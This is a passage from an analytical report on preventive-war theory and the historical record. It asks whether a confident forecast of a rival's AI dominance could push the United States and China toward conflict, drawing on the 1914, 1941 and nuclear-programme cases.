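Patell and Guest conclude that reassurance is hard when a rival is sure that the United States will gain an overwhelming advantage and that it wants to abuse that advantage. They think credible restraint may be possible even then, with enough policy effort and some technical breakthroughs. They are more hopeful about the realistic case, in which the rival doubts that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain it, or that the United States would abuse it. If the rival expects to catch up eventually, a promise of restraint also has to last only until then.

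The declining state in the earlier model strikes when it sees more than a 45 percent chance that its share will fall to 0.1. Suppose its share falls only if the rising state becomes dominant and then abuses its position. To prevent a strike, the rising state must persuade the declining state that the chance of abuse after dominance is below 45 percent if dominance is certain, below 60 percent if the chance of dominance is 75 percent, and below 90 percent if it is 50 percent. With a shared forecast that removed doubt about dominance, both governments would understand why they needed guarantees, but those guarantees would have to be much stronger.

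A promise not to trample also leaves out much of what a declining state fears. A dominant country could keep the promise and still dictate the kind of peace terms that, in Fearon's account, declining states usually strike to avoid.

### Containment as a test of intentions

A declining state that is unsure of its rival's intentions can contain the rival to a limited degree, without going to war, instead of just waiting for a believable promise. Brandon Yoder's *Hedging for Better Bets* (2019) finds that this can make the rising state's cooperation more informative about those intentions.

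Suppose a hostile rising state could gain 1 unit by acting aggressively now, or 2 by waiting until it is stronger. It will cooperate in the meantime, as a friendly state would, so the declining state can't tell which kind it faces. If limited containment cuts the later gain to 0.8, the hostile state does better by acting now. A rising state that keeps cooperating then gives some evidence that it is friendly, and the declining state has less reason to strike.

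The same reasoning explains why Patell and Guest are more pessimistic about signals. They assume dominance would be so valuable that an aggressive government would do almost anything to achieve it safely. If a forecast put the later gain at 20 instead of 2, the declining state would have to cut that gain by more than 95 percent before its rival's cooperation became a credible signal. Containment on that scale would be hard to call limited and might look like the start of a war.

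### Making the prize smaller

A rising state might also make war less attractive by limiting what its rival could win. In *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, the declining state is considering a trade war, and the rising state can remove a barrier that holds down the value of trade between them. If the rising state keeps the barrier until power has shifted, both states lose some trade, but the declining state has less reason to fight because the market it could capture is less valuable.

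Suppose, with the usual numbers, that the barrier cuts the value of the market to 0.4 per period and that a war would make the barrier permanent. War is then worth 0.7 to the declining state, compared with 2.5 without the barrier. Peace is worth up to 0.8, because the rising state can concede the 0.4 available today and will remove the barrier afterwards, when the declining state's 10 percent share of the full market is worth another 0.4. The rising state can therefore avoid war by giving its rival 0.7, which leaves it with 3.7, more than the 1.5 it would get by opening the market and fighting. The barrier prevents war only if it destroys at least 55 percent of the market's present value.

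The paper applies this to the United States and China. It argues that the Chinese market was worth too little to justify a trade war while trade barriers remained high. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, trade grew enormously, and the United States started a trade war in 2018. This sequence fits the model, but 17 years is a long delay, and the politics of American manufacturing could also explain the timing.

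The idea applies only partly to AI. A government that hoped to take over its rival's AI industry would gain less if that industry were less productive or couldn't survive a war. But a government that attacked data centres to slow its rival down wouldn't be trying to capture anything.

### A deal before the winner is known

In 1971 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that early public information can make everyone worse off by making insurance impossible. Two farmers who each fear that lightning will burn down their own barn can agree to share the cost of rebuilding. If they first learn from a perfect forecast whose barn will burn, the other farmer has no reason to sign.

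The patient state lost its insurance in the same way when a perfect forecast warned of the fall. If it had accepted the earlier concession of 0.7 in return for promising peace, it would get 1.1 units by keeping the promise and 2.5 by attacking, so it would need some other reason to keep its word.

A race that either side might win seems more promising, because each side has a reason to insure against losing. Suppose two states have equal power today, and each has an even chance of being the one that gets 0.9 of the future. Each expects 2.5 units from peace and 2 from war. As in the earlier example of a race, they stay at peace until they learn who will win, and then the loser attacks, because it can get at most 1.4 by keeping the peace. The news lowers each side's expected payoff by 0.5, so before it arrived both would have gained from a deal that could hold afterward.

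An agreement to share the future equally, whoever wins, would fail. The loser would prefer it to war, but the winner could gain 1.6 by breaking it once the shift was complete. The loser would expect this and attack as soon as the news arrived.

The deal is more likely to work if the states exchange lasting assets before they know the result. To stay at peace, the loser needs all of today's unit and at least 0.25 of the future, but its own power guarantees it only 0.1 of the future. It would be enough for each state to hold a stake in the other's economy worth the remaining 0.15, if the winner could not confiscate it. The trade-barrier paper cites Krainin and colleagues (2022), who find that opening capital markets to rival states can resolve the commitment problem. Each state could buy shares in the other's AI companies, though a dominant winner might seize them. Each could also host some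 of the other's chips, as Patell and Guest suggest for a third country, so that the loser would have assets in its physical possession.

Overconfidence might prevent even an exchange of stakes. A government that saw an 80 percent chance of winning would expect 2.8 units from the exchange and only 2 from the war that would follow without it, so it should still sign unless it also believed that the loser would give in without fighting.

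So the best time to settle may be after both states are convinced that AI will make one of them dominant, but before they know which. Knowing how much is at stake gives them a reason to insure against losing, until a forecast shows which one will win.

### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have started to talk about AI, though more about accidents than about power. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that they held their first AI dialogue shortly before President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026. After the summit, the White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

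The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The Greek technology outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House gave no starting date and that nobody had defined which incidents would count or what each side would disclose. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. He added that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents.

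A working channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack, the kind of misreading that worries Kreps. It would not limit how powerful either country became. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described somewhat broader aims in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Common tests could give both governments the same evidence about what AI can do, and so a better basis for a shared forecast.

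Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua described Xi's position more generally, as keeping AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). No written statement from the talks included the understanding (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). This is cheap talk in Patell and Guest's terms, since neither government would lose much by breaking a promise it never published.

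Trump also announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, though he had previously resisted such guardrails. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) gives no details of their content or when the two countries would negotiate them. On the same trip, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

The United States continued to compete with China over chips, placing new restrictions on Chinese access to advanced processors through data centres in other countries, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. If China is the rising state, these restrictions could be the limited containment that Yoder describes. If the United States is about to pull ahead through AI, the restrictions make the coming shift larger, so a settlement would have to compensate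 China more.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official whom VOA also quoted, thought September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could support. He said that China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Under the insurance argument, uncertainty about who will lead should make cooperation easier, because neither side can be sure it won't need the protection. But neither government has publicly proposed limiting its own AI power or giving the other a stake in it. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

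## What declining great powers forecast and what they did

The United States and China have not yet had to decide whether to start a war over a forecast about AI, but earlier governments faced similar choices about railways, oil and atomic bombs. Japan in 1904 and 1941 and Germany in 1914 went to war, while Britain around 1900 and the United States after 1945 did not. All of them expected to lose ground to a rival, so comparing them is a rough test of whether the governments that attacked were more certain of their decline than those that held back.

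### Germany in 1914

Before the First World War, German generals thought they had until about 1917, when Russia was due to finish reforming its army and modernising its railways. The railways mattered because Germany's only war plan, the Schlieffen Plan, assumed that Russia would take weeks to assemble its army. Germany would use those weeks to defeat France and then turn east. If Russia could mobilise faster, the plan would fail. Levy points out that the generals were confident they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but doubted they could beat Russia and France together after 1917.

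The political scientist Dong Sun Lee argues that Germany's war plan shaped its motive for preventive war. An army planning to defend would have been less threatened by faster Russian trains, so part of the power shift the generals feared came from their own choice of strategy.

The best-known record of German leaders' thinking is Admiral Georg Alexander von Müller's diary entry for 8 December 1912, translated in German History in Documents and Images' *The "War Council" (December 1912)*. Kaiser Wilhelm II had just learned that Britain would help France against a German attack. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, told him that war was inevitable and "the sooner, the better". Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz wanted to wait a year and a half. Moltke replied that the navy would not be ready even then, and that the army's position would keep getting worse because Germany's opponents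 could afford to arm faster.

In June 1914, a year and a half after that meeting, the assassination of the Austrian heir in Sarajevo set off the crisis that led to war. Historians who think Germany planned the war have cited the meeting as evidence. But Müller wrote that it produced almost no results, and that Moltke had not concluded from his own argument that Germany should send Russia or France an ultimatum. The Kaiser only asked for a press campaign to make a war against Russia more popular.

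Moltke had not changed his mind by the spring of 1914. The magazine Mental Floss quotes him telling the foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Germany had to fight a preventive war while it "could still more or less pass the test". According to the historian Ivo Nikolai Lambi, the army thought that summer a good moment because it believed that the Russian army lacked confidence, that a change in the terms of military service had weakened France, and that Germany had better artillery than either. In an appraisal sent to the chancellor on 29 July (Moltke 1914, *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*), Moltke pushed for mobilisation against Russia and accepted that France would probably join the war.

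Historians still dispute how far these fears drove the decision. Some earlier historians dismissed Moltke's talk of war as a weak man's attempt to sound decisive, and took his hesitation over mobilisation as a sign that he didn't want war. Mombauer, in *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War*, thinks Moltke did more to push Germany into war than anyone had assumed. He called for war too often, and with too much conviction, for historians to ignore, and by 1914 civilian leaders often accepted the army's reasoning uncritically.

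The evidence is thin because Moltke's son burned most of his father's papers in 1945. Moltke's widow had published a heavily edited selection in 1922, when Germany's guilt for the war was a bitter political question, and Mombauer thinks she probably left out anything incriminating. What survives may understate how much Moltke wanted war.

A Russian report quoted in *A Russian Assessment of German Policy, 1912-1914* (Mark's Russian Military History) concluded that Germany was preparing vigorously for war and would probably begin it, partly because only a sudden attack would give Germany anything like an even chance against the British fleet. Levy asks but does not answer why Russia, if Germany had such a strong motive to attack, confronted it in 1914 instead of buying time until the Russian army was ready. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a rising state that expects its rival to see its build-up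 and attack would not build up. Russia, by contrast, armed where Germany could see it and then stood firm in the crisis.

### Japan in 1904 and 1941

According to Levy, Japan was worried in 1904 that Russia was finishing the trans-Siberian railway, expanding its Far Eastern fleet and fortifying Port Arthur, its naval base in Manchuria. Japan attacked that February and won a costly war.

Japan's leaders were more certain of their country's decline than of victory. The Japanese chief of staff gave Japan even odds of winning, while the Russians were nearly certain that they would win. If "nearly certain" means 90 percent, the two estimates add up to 140 percent, well above the 120 percent at which bargaining broke down in the earlier example.

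A shared forecast might have persuaded Russia to make Japan a better offer over Korea and Manchuria. But Japan would still have needed a reason to trust that offer once Russia could bring a larger army east by rail. Both of Fearon's explanations for war, private information and the inability to commit to a deal, fit the Russo-Japanese War, and better information would have addressed only the first.

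In 1941 Japan attacked the United States, a far stronger country. Levy calls this an important exception to the pattern that weaker states rarely fight preventive wars against stronger rivals that are still pulling ahead. He thinks Japan worried most about its shortage of resources and its inability to keep up with the American economy. In a commentary published alongside Levy's, Dale Copeland traces those fears to the trade restrictions of the Depression, which threatened to cut Japan off from raw materials. He describes a desperate war that Japan's leaders saw as the lesser of two evils.

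The United States stopped selling Japan oil in the summer of 1941, and it had already begun building a fleet that Japan could not match. At the end of July Osami Nagano, the chief of the naval staff, told the emperor that Japan's oil would last about two years, or eighteen months if the country went to war. He also admitted that he was not sure Japan would win.

In the report's model, a state with such poor prospects should not attack. If war costs the declining state 0.5 and it has a 30 percent chance of winning, war is worth 1 unit to it ($5 \times 0.3 - 0.5$), which the rising state can match by conceding all of today's unit. So Japan's leaders either thought their chances were better than this, thought the peace on offer was worth less than nothing, or were not comparing expected values. Levy favours the last explanation and sees Japan's attack as a good example of leaders gambling to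 avoid a loss.

The forecast also depended on Japan's own decisions. The United States would probably have resumed oil sales if Japan had withdrawn from China, which its leaders refused to do. Japan and the United States could agree about how long the oil would last and still disagree about whether Japan would give up its conquests to get more.

### The United States and its shrinking nuclear lead

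After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, officials in Washington wanted to know when the Soviet arsenal would be large enough to threaten American cities. In April 1950 the State Department official Paul Nitze and his colleagues gave President Harry Truman their estimate in the policy paper *NSC 68*. They judged that within four years the Soviet Union could seriously damage vital centres in the United States if it achieved surprise and the Americans strengthened their defences no more than they already planned.

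The forecast in NSC-68 was less certain than the date it gave suggested. *Excerpts from NSC-68* includes the estimates behind the forecast, which the intelligence agencies agreed on while admitting that they did not know the Soviet capability accurately.

| Date | Estimated Soviet atomic bombs |
|---|---|
| Mid-1950 | 10–20 |
| Mid-1951 | 25–40 |
| Mid-1952 | 45–90 |
| Mid-1953 | 70–135 |
| Mid-1954 | 200 |

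The agencies gave a range for every year except the last, where they should have been least sure.

Nitze and his colleagues also feared that two large arsenals might provoke a war rather than deter one, because whichever side struck first would gain so much. Some Americans concluded that their country should strike first. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) describes how airpower theorists reasoned that no defence could stop every bomber, so it made sense to destroy the enemy's bombers before they took off. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel peace. A few days later the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites if ordered to.

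Historians disagree about how serious this talk was. Marc Trachtenberg argues that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger in the Cold War than many scholars think, according to an H-Diplo/ISSF review of his work. Truman rejected the idea in a broadcast that September. His successor, Dwight Eisenhower, considered it in September 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state that if an endless arms race became unbearable, the country might have to ask whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment. But in August 1954 he told reporters that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed a preventive war.

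One reason for restraint was that an attack might not have worked. In June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them, while the Soviet Union could reach America only by one-way bomber flights or by smuggling bombs into harbours. Yet a military committee had concluded in May 1949 that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, according to the historian David Holloway. *NSC 68* likewise called it doubtful that an atomic attack would make the Soviet government ask for terms or keep its army out of Western Europe. By Eisenhower's time both countries had tested thermonuclear weapons, so a war could have been much more destructive.

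There were also moral and political objections to preventive war. *NSC 68* held that the United States could fight only in response to aggression so clear that the overwhelming majority of Americans would accept the use of force. The United States was not even prepared to use its atomic superiority to threaten the Soviet Union into better agreements. Levy quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought that Americans would support bold action only if they were very angry or very frightened, and that an adversary's growing strength would not frighten them enough.

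The third reason is the most useful for comparison with Germany, because Nitze and his colleagues thought the United States could stop its decline without a war. *NSC 68* compared four courses of action: carrying on as before, isolation, war, and a rapid build-up of military, economic and political strength. It chose the build-up, arguing that the United States and its allies had far more economic and military potential than the Soviet bloc but had failed to use it. It also argued that spending more would delay the day when a surprise attack looked attractive to Soviet leaders. Germany's rivals could outspend it, and Moltke had told the Kaiser that Germany could not stop its decline without a war.

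They also considered a settlement that would put atomic weapons under international control. They concluded that America would benefit in the long term if both sides could give the weapons up, but they did not expect a reliable agreement. The United States would give up a much larger stockpile and might get little warning if the Soviet Union broke its word. Inspectors would need unlimited access to Soviet territory, which the Soviet system could not tolerate. They noted that an early agreement would be safer than a late one, because the Soviet Union could hide more bomb material as its stockpile grew.

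Bas and Coe suggest that American leaders put off war because they thought they had years left. That may explain their restraint before 1949, but not afterwards, when they had a specific date in mind and it was close. Historians can't easily rank the other reasons for restraint, because they were all reasons for the same decision.

### Britain and the rise of the United States

Britain foresaw its decline relative to the United States much earlier. In 1878 William Gladstone, a former and future prime minister, wrote that America could and probably would take Britain's commercial primacy. Americans hardly disputed the forecast, and Gladstone wrote that he had no wish to complain about the prospect.

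Britain then gave way in one dispute after another. It accepted arbitration over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana, in 1901 gave up its right to share control of a canal through Central America, and lost most of what Canada had claimed in the Alaska boundary dispute of 1903.

This is roughly the outcome the model predicts for a slow power shift, except that the declining state made most of the visible concessions. In Fearon's account it would have had to make them anyway, and Britain gave up little that it would have fought for. The political scientists Kim and Morrow argue that when states can anticipate a change in power, the rising state's demands are met as it grows, so grievances don't build up and cause a major war.

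The forecast was confident and shared, but the shift it predicted was unusually easy for Britain to accept. Levy thinks a declining state in a world of several great powers has less reason to fight, because it can find allies and because a war would weaken it against everyone else. Britain had more dangerous rivals than the United States, above all Germany, which was building a large navy across the North Sea. A war with the United States would also have put Canada at risk. Many historians add that the two countries shared a language and political traditions, so Britain had less to fear from American power than from Russian or German power.

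### What the statistics add

Five well-known cases cannot show how often an expected decline leads to war. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, tried to answer that question statistically. Earlier tests had a basic problem, because preventive war depends on what leaders expect to happen to their power, while most data record only the power that states had. Bell and Johnson built a model to predict future power and used it to estimate each state's future chance of winning a war against a given rival. They then tested whether a state with better prospects was more likely to be attacked.

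As a state's expected future chance of winning rose, so did the probability that the other state would start a war against it. This supports the claim that expected power shifts contribute to wars beyond the famous examples. It is much weaker evidence of whether a particular government will attack, since war is rare for almost any pair of states in any given year.

The measure is also a proxy for leaders' expectations. In the 1940s, American agencies expected the Soviet bomb later than it came, and a model fitted to the historical record would not necessarily make the same mistake. Levy warns that the usual statistical indicators, such as the size of armies, economies and populations, miss sudden jumps in strength. A model that relies on those indicators may miss the shifts that frightened Japan in 1904 and Germany in 1914.

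The same expected chance of winning can come from a confident forecast or an uncertain one. A state whose chance is now 0.6 could expect 0.4 because it is certain to fall to 0.4, or because it has a 40 percent chance of falling to 0.1. In the report's model, both forecasts make preventive war equally tempting. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) uses a different model, in which less probable but more extreme power shifts are the most dangerous. If that is right, a small chance of total defeat could be worse for peace than the near certainty of a modest decline. The paper's statistical evidence, from pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992, concerns a different prediction, that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely.

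### Whether confidence separates the wars from the peaceful cases

The table compares the five cases. The judgements of confidence are rough, because leaders seldom put numbers on their fears.

| Case | Forecast | Confidence in decline | Confidence in winning a war now | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1904 | Russia much stronger in East Asia once its railway was finished | High | About even | War |
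| Germany, 1914 | Might lose a two-front war by 1917 | High | Moderate | War |
| Japan, 1941 | Oil gone within about two years, fleet outbuilt | High | Low | War |
| United States, 1950 | 200 Soviet bombs by mid-1954 | High, though numbers uncertain | Low for a quick victory | Rearmament |
| Britain, around 1900 | United States predominant, no date | High | Poor in North America | Concessions |

All five governments were confident that they were declining, so confidence does not distinguish the three that attacked from the two that did not. Their chances of winning don't either, since Japan attacked in 1941 with the worst odds of the three. Britain's forecast included a date, which may help explain why it was calm, but the US forecast included one too.

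The clearest difference between the declining powers that went to war and those that did not is whether their governments thought they could stop their decline or live with it. Levy lists armaments, allies and economic recovery among the alternatives that reduce the incentive for preventive war. The United States had all of these, and Britain could accept American predominance. Moltke thought Germany would fall further behind each year. Japan could not halt a Russian railway by spending more in 1904, and in 1941 it could get oil peacefully only by giving up what it had been fighting for. If this explanation is right, a confident forecast of a rival's AI dominance would be less dangerous when the lagging state still saw a way to catch up.

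That explanation fits five cases, but they were chosen partly because they are famous, and historians write more about wars than about wars that never happened. Britain and France did nothing to stop Prussia's rise in the mid-eighteenth century because they were occupied with each other. Levy mentions that German leaders before 1914 feared Britain would attack their navy as it had attacked the Danish fleet at Copenhagen in 1807, but Britain never did. If governments confidently expected to decline in 100 cases and went to war in five, a historian who studied only the five wars would find a confident forecast every time and might wrongly conclude that such forecasts usually lead to war.

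Hindsight distorts the peaceful cases as well. Many people later thought Britain and France should have fought Germany when it sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, instead of waiting three years while it rearmed. Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill applied similar reasoning to the Soviet Union while the United States still had its nuclear monopoly. But Levy cites Scott Silverstone's argument that British and French leaders feared in 1936 that even a successful war would lose public support and leave an unstable peace. The Soviet Union acquired nuclear weapons but never fought the war that advocates of an early attack had wanted to prevent.

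A war also makes it impossible to check whether the forecast was right. Nobody can know how strong Russia would have been in 1917 without the war, because by then three years of fighting had worn out its army and a revolution had overthrown the tsar.

Leaders may also use a forecast to justify something they already want. Dean Acheson, Truman's secretary of state, said *NSC 68* was meant to "bludgeon the mass mind" of government into responding, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"*. He wanted rearmament, and a year of danger helped him argue for it. Moltke was calling for war in December 1912, before Russia had adopted the programme it was due to finish in 1917. He already believed Germany's position was getting worse, and the Russian programme gave him a deadline.

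## How confident the intelligence was before strikes on nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes allow a better test than the wars of 1914 and 1941, for which historians have to guess how confident German and Japanese leaders were. American intelligence agencies wrote down their forecasts about nuclear programmes, and since the early 2000s they have often stated their confidence in the main ones. A rival's first bomb is also the nearest historical equivalent of a rival's AGI, because it arrives at an uncertain date and an attack might delay it.

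### What agencies mean by confidence

An American intelligence analyst who calls an event "likely" should mean that it has a 55 to 80 percent chance of happening. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sets seven such bands for the agencies, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5 percent) to "almost certain" (95 to 99 percent). Confidence, by contrast, describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement are. An analyst can be highly confident that a tossed coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, but have very little confidence in an estimate that there is a 50 percent chance a foreign leader has ordered a bomb.

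The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint estimates, rates its confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low. *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013) reprints its definitions. High confidence generally means that the information is of high quality or that the question allows a solid judgement, though the judgement can still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced but not well enough corroborated. Low confidence means that the information is fragmentary or questionable, or that the analysts have serious concerns about the sources.

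The rules forbid analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because senior readers confused the two. Analysts have trouble with them too, according to a critique from the National Intelligence University (2024). Every agency bases its confidence level first on the quality of its sources, but some also consider the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. "Moderate" seems to have become the default. The two scales also can't be entirely independent. In the critique's example, an analyst writes that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow and that he has low confidence in this. That makes no sense, because weak evidence can't justify near certainty.

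In the report's model, a state that must decide at once strikes if it sees more than a 45 percent chance that its power will fall, however good or bad the evidence for that estimate. If the state can wait, its confidence in the estimate also matters, because better reconnaissance is more likely to change a low-confidence estimate. Low confidence is therefore a reason to keep gathering intelligence, unless it will soon be too late to strike.

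### Two programmes the United States left alone

American forecasts of the first Chinese nuclear test changed considerably. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reports that in December 1960 analysts thought 1963 the most probable date. They had little evidence, because satellites had only just begun to photograph China and U-2 spy planes could not easily reach the important sites. According to *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014), the agencies thought in 1962 that a test in early 1963 was possible but expected a delay, perhaps of several years. By December 1962 they were drafting an admission that the evidence was "not now adequate to make a confident judgment", and they left the draft unfinished while they waited for more evidence. The Air Force dissented and predicted a test in 1963 or 1964.

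In 1963 spy planes photographed what analysts took to be a plutonium reactor at Baotou. The agencies forecast that China could test a bomb by early 1964, though most of the analysts privately expected a later test. China tested one on 16 October 1964. The Air Force was right about China, although it had greatly exaggerated the missile gap.

The agencies were roughly right about the date of China's first test, but their estimate rested on the mistaken assumption that China would use plutonium, as the earlier nuclear powers had in their first tests. The Chinese bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. American aircraft had photographed the plant in 1959, but analysts thought it could not yet have made enough. A raid on only the suspected plutonium plants would have left China able to build a uranium bomb.

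President Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be the worst event of the 1960s. He mused about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy China's nuclear facilities, of which he believed there were only a couple. His officials sounded out the Soviet Union about acting together, and after Khrushchev rebuffed them, they studied air attacks and a raid by commandos from Taiwan. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later described this as talk rather than serious planning, but the documents that Burr and Richelson found include contingency planning for air attacks.

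During 1964, evidence that China would soon test a bomb grew stronger, but the case for an attack weakened because US officials had changed their minds about what a Chinese bomb would mean. In late 1963, Robert Johnson of the State Department concluded that it would not change the balance of power in East Asia. A State Department study in April 1964 found that a Chinese bomb did not justify actions that would do great political damage or carry high military risks, and warned that a strike might miss important plants. It recommended no change of policy, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk received it favourably, according to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017).

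Other officials expected much worse. That October a Pentagon office warned that by 1980 the United States might have to think in terms of 100 million American deaths in any serious conflict with China. The intelligence agencies hedged in 1963, writing that Chinese leaders would probably react rationally to having a bomb but might embark on "radical new external courses". Richard Ewing, a State Department analyst, wanted to delete the passage because he thought the agencies had included it only so they could say afterwards that they had given a warning.

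By September 1964 the United States was sure enough that China would carry out its first nuclear test to announce it in advance, but did not attack. President Johnson was running for election, and the Soviet Union was still unwilling to help.

In late 1993 American intelligence agencies thought there was a better than even chance that North Korea had already built one or two bombs. The following spring North Korea unloaded reactor fuel at Yongbyon that contained enough plutonium for about five more. The United States knew where the reactor was and had a plan to destroy it. William Perry, the defence secretary, later wrote that he was confident an attack could destroy the site without spreading radiation.

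He also expected the attack to start a war. Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas* gives the military's estimate that such a war would cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang that June, and in October North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme. It tested its first bomb in 2006. The American government was highly confident in its intelligence and its bombers, but in the model's terms $c$ was far too large.

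### Osirak and its after-effects

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. The Israeli government said that the reactor would start up within months and that bombing it after that could spread radioactive material over the city. Israel therefore had little time left to strike, although an Iraqi bomb was still years away. The heads of Israel's foreign and military intelligence services opposed the raid. Prime Minister Menachem Begin, who feared another Holocaust, overruled them.

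Supporters of Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor argue that Iraq might otherwise have had a bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. After the Gulf War Dick Cheney, then the American defence secretary, thanked the general who had commanded Israel's air force during the raid for making his job easier. Sceptics reply that Osirak was badly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that French technicians and international inspectors would probably have noticed an attempt. Kreps and Fuhrmann's *Attacking the Atom* cites two sceptics, Richard Betts, who called his article "The Osirak Fallacy", and Dan Reiter, who put the word "success" in quotation marks in the title of his.

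The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid led Saddam Hussein to start a secret nuclear weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. In her account, the programme was very inefficient, and Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon ten years later. The dispute over the raid's effects can't be settled completely, since it depends on what Saddam would have done with a working reactor.

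The raid also made Iraq's nuclear programme harder to monitor. In 1981 the reactor stood in the open, with foreigners working in it. Iraq hid its later uranium enrichment work well enough to surprise the inspectors who uncovered it after the Gulf War.

### One president and three estimates

In October 2002, American analysts cited those surprise discoveries after the Gulf War as proof of how much Iraq could conceal, according to *Key Judgments* (2002), a declassified summary published by the Federation of American Scientists. The Senate intelligence committee's *Explaining Uncertainties* reports that they had high confidence they were failing to detect parts of Iraq's weapons programmes. Analysts who believe this will not be reassured when they find no evidence of a weapons programme.

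In their October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, US intelligence agencies gave three forecasts of when Iraq might have a nuclear weapon. If Iraq had to produce the fissile material itself, it probably could not make a weapon until 2007 to 2009. If it obtained the right equipment in 2002, it might have enough material by 2005 to 2007, which the agencies thought much less likely. If it acquired the material abroad, it could make a weapon within several months to a year.

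CBS News reported that the agencies had moderate confidence in the forecast of 2007 to 2009 and high confidence in the forecast of months to a year. But the second forecast applied only if Iraq obtained material it did not have. A reader who remembered "high confidence" and "months" would have had a frightening and mistaken idea of what the analysts thought.

The agencies also disagreed. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive programme, and refused to predict "the completion of activities it does not now see happening". Much of the argument was about aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy, which most agencies thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The State Department's bureau thought they were probably for artillery rockets. The Energy Department's experts agreed that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges,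 but their department still believed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme.

A case for preventive war also needs a forecast of what the rival will do with its weapons. The agencies had low confidence in their judgments about when Saddam would use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, whether he would attack the United States secretly, and whether he would share weapons with al-Qaeda if he became desperate.

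The CIA released a public version of the classified estimate a week before Congress voted on the use of force, and members mostly saw that version. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found striking differences between the two versions. Treverton says the public version became a central argument for war, directed especially at reluctant Democrats.

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 and found no nuclear weapons. Investigators concluded that Iraq's nuclear programme had ended in 1991, and a presidential commission called the US intelligence agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraqi weapons. The agencies had, however, correctly judged with moderate confidence that Iraq did not have nuclear weapons, as a defence of their estimate reposted by ProCon points out. Debs and Monteiro think the invasion fits their model, in which a state attacks an unarmed rival because it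 can't be sure the rival is unarmed.

Four years later President George W. Bush had much better evidence about Syria and decided not to attack. In FAS's transcript *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), anonymous officials explain what they knew. By 2003 American agencies thought that North Korean nuclear specialists were probably working with Syria on something nuclear. In 2005 they heard of a project in eastern Syria, and satellite photographs of the area showed a large building near the Euphrates. They couldn't tell what it was for, partly because Syria had added thin walls and a false roof to hide its shape. In the spring of 2007 they acquired dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some of them inside the building, that showed a reactor. Construction visible from outside was finished by early August, so the reactor might have started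 at any time after that.

The officials had told Bush four things, which they believed with different levels of confidence.

| Claim | Confidence before the strike |
|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High |
| North Korea and Syria had cooperated on nuclear matters for a decade | High |
| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | Medium, and higher afterwards |
| Syria wanted the reactor to make fuel for nuclear weapons | Low |

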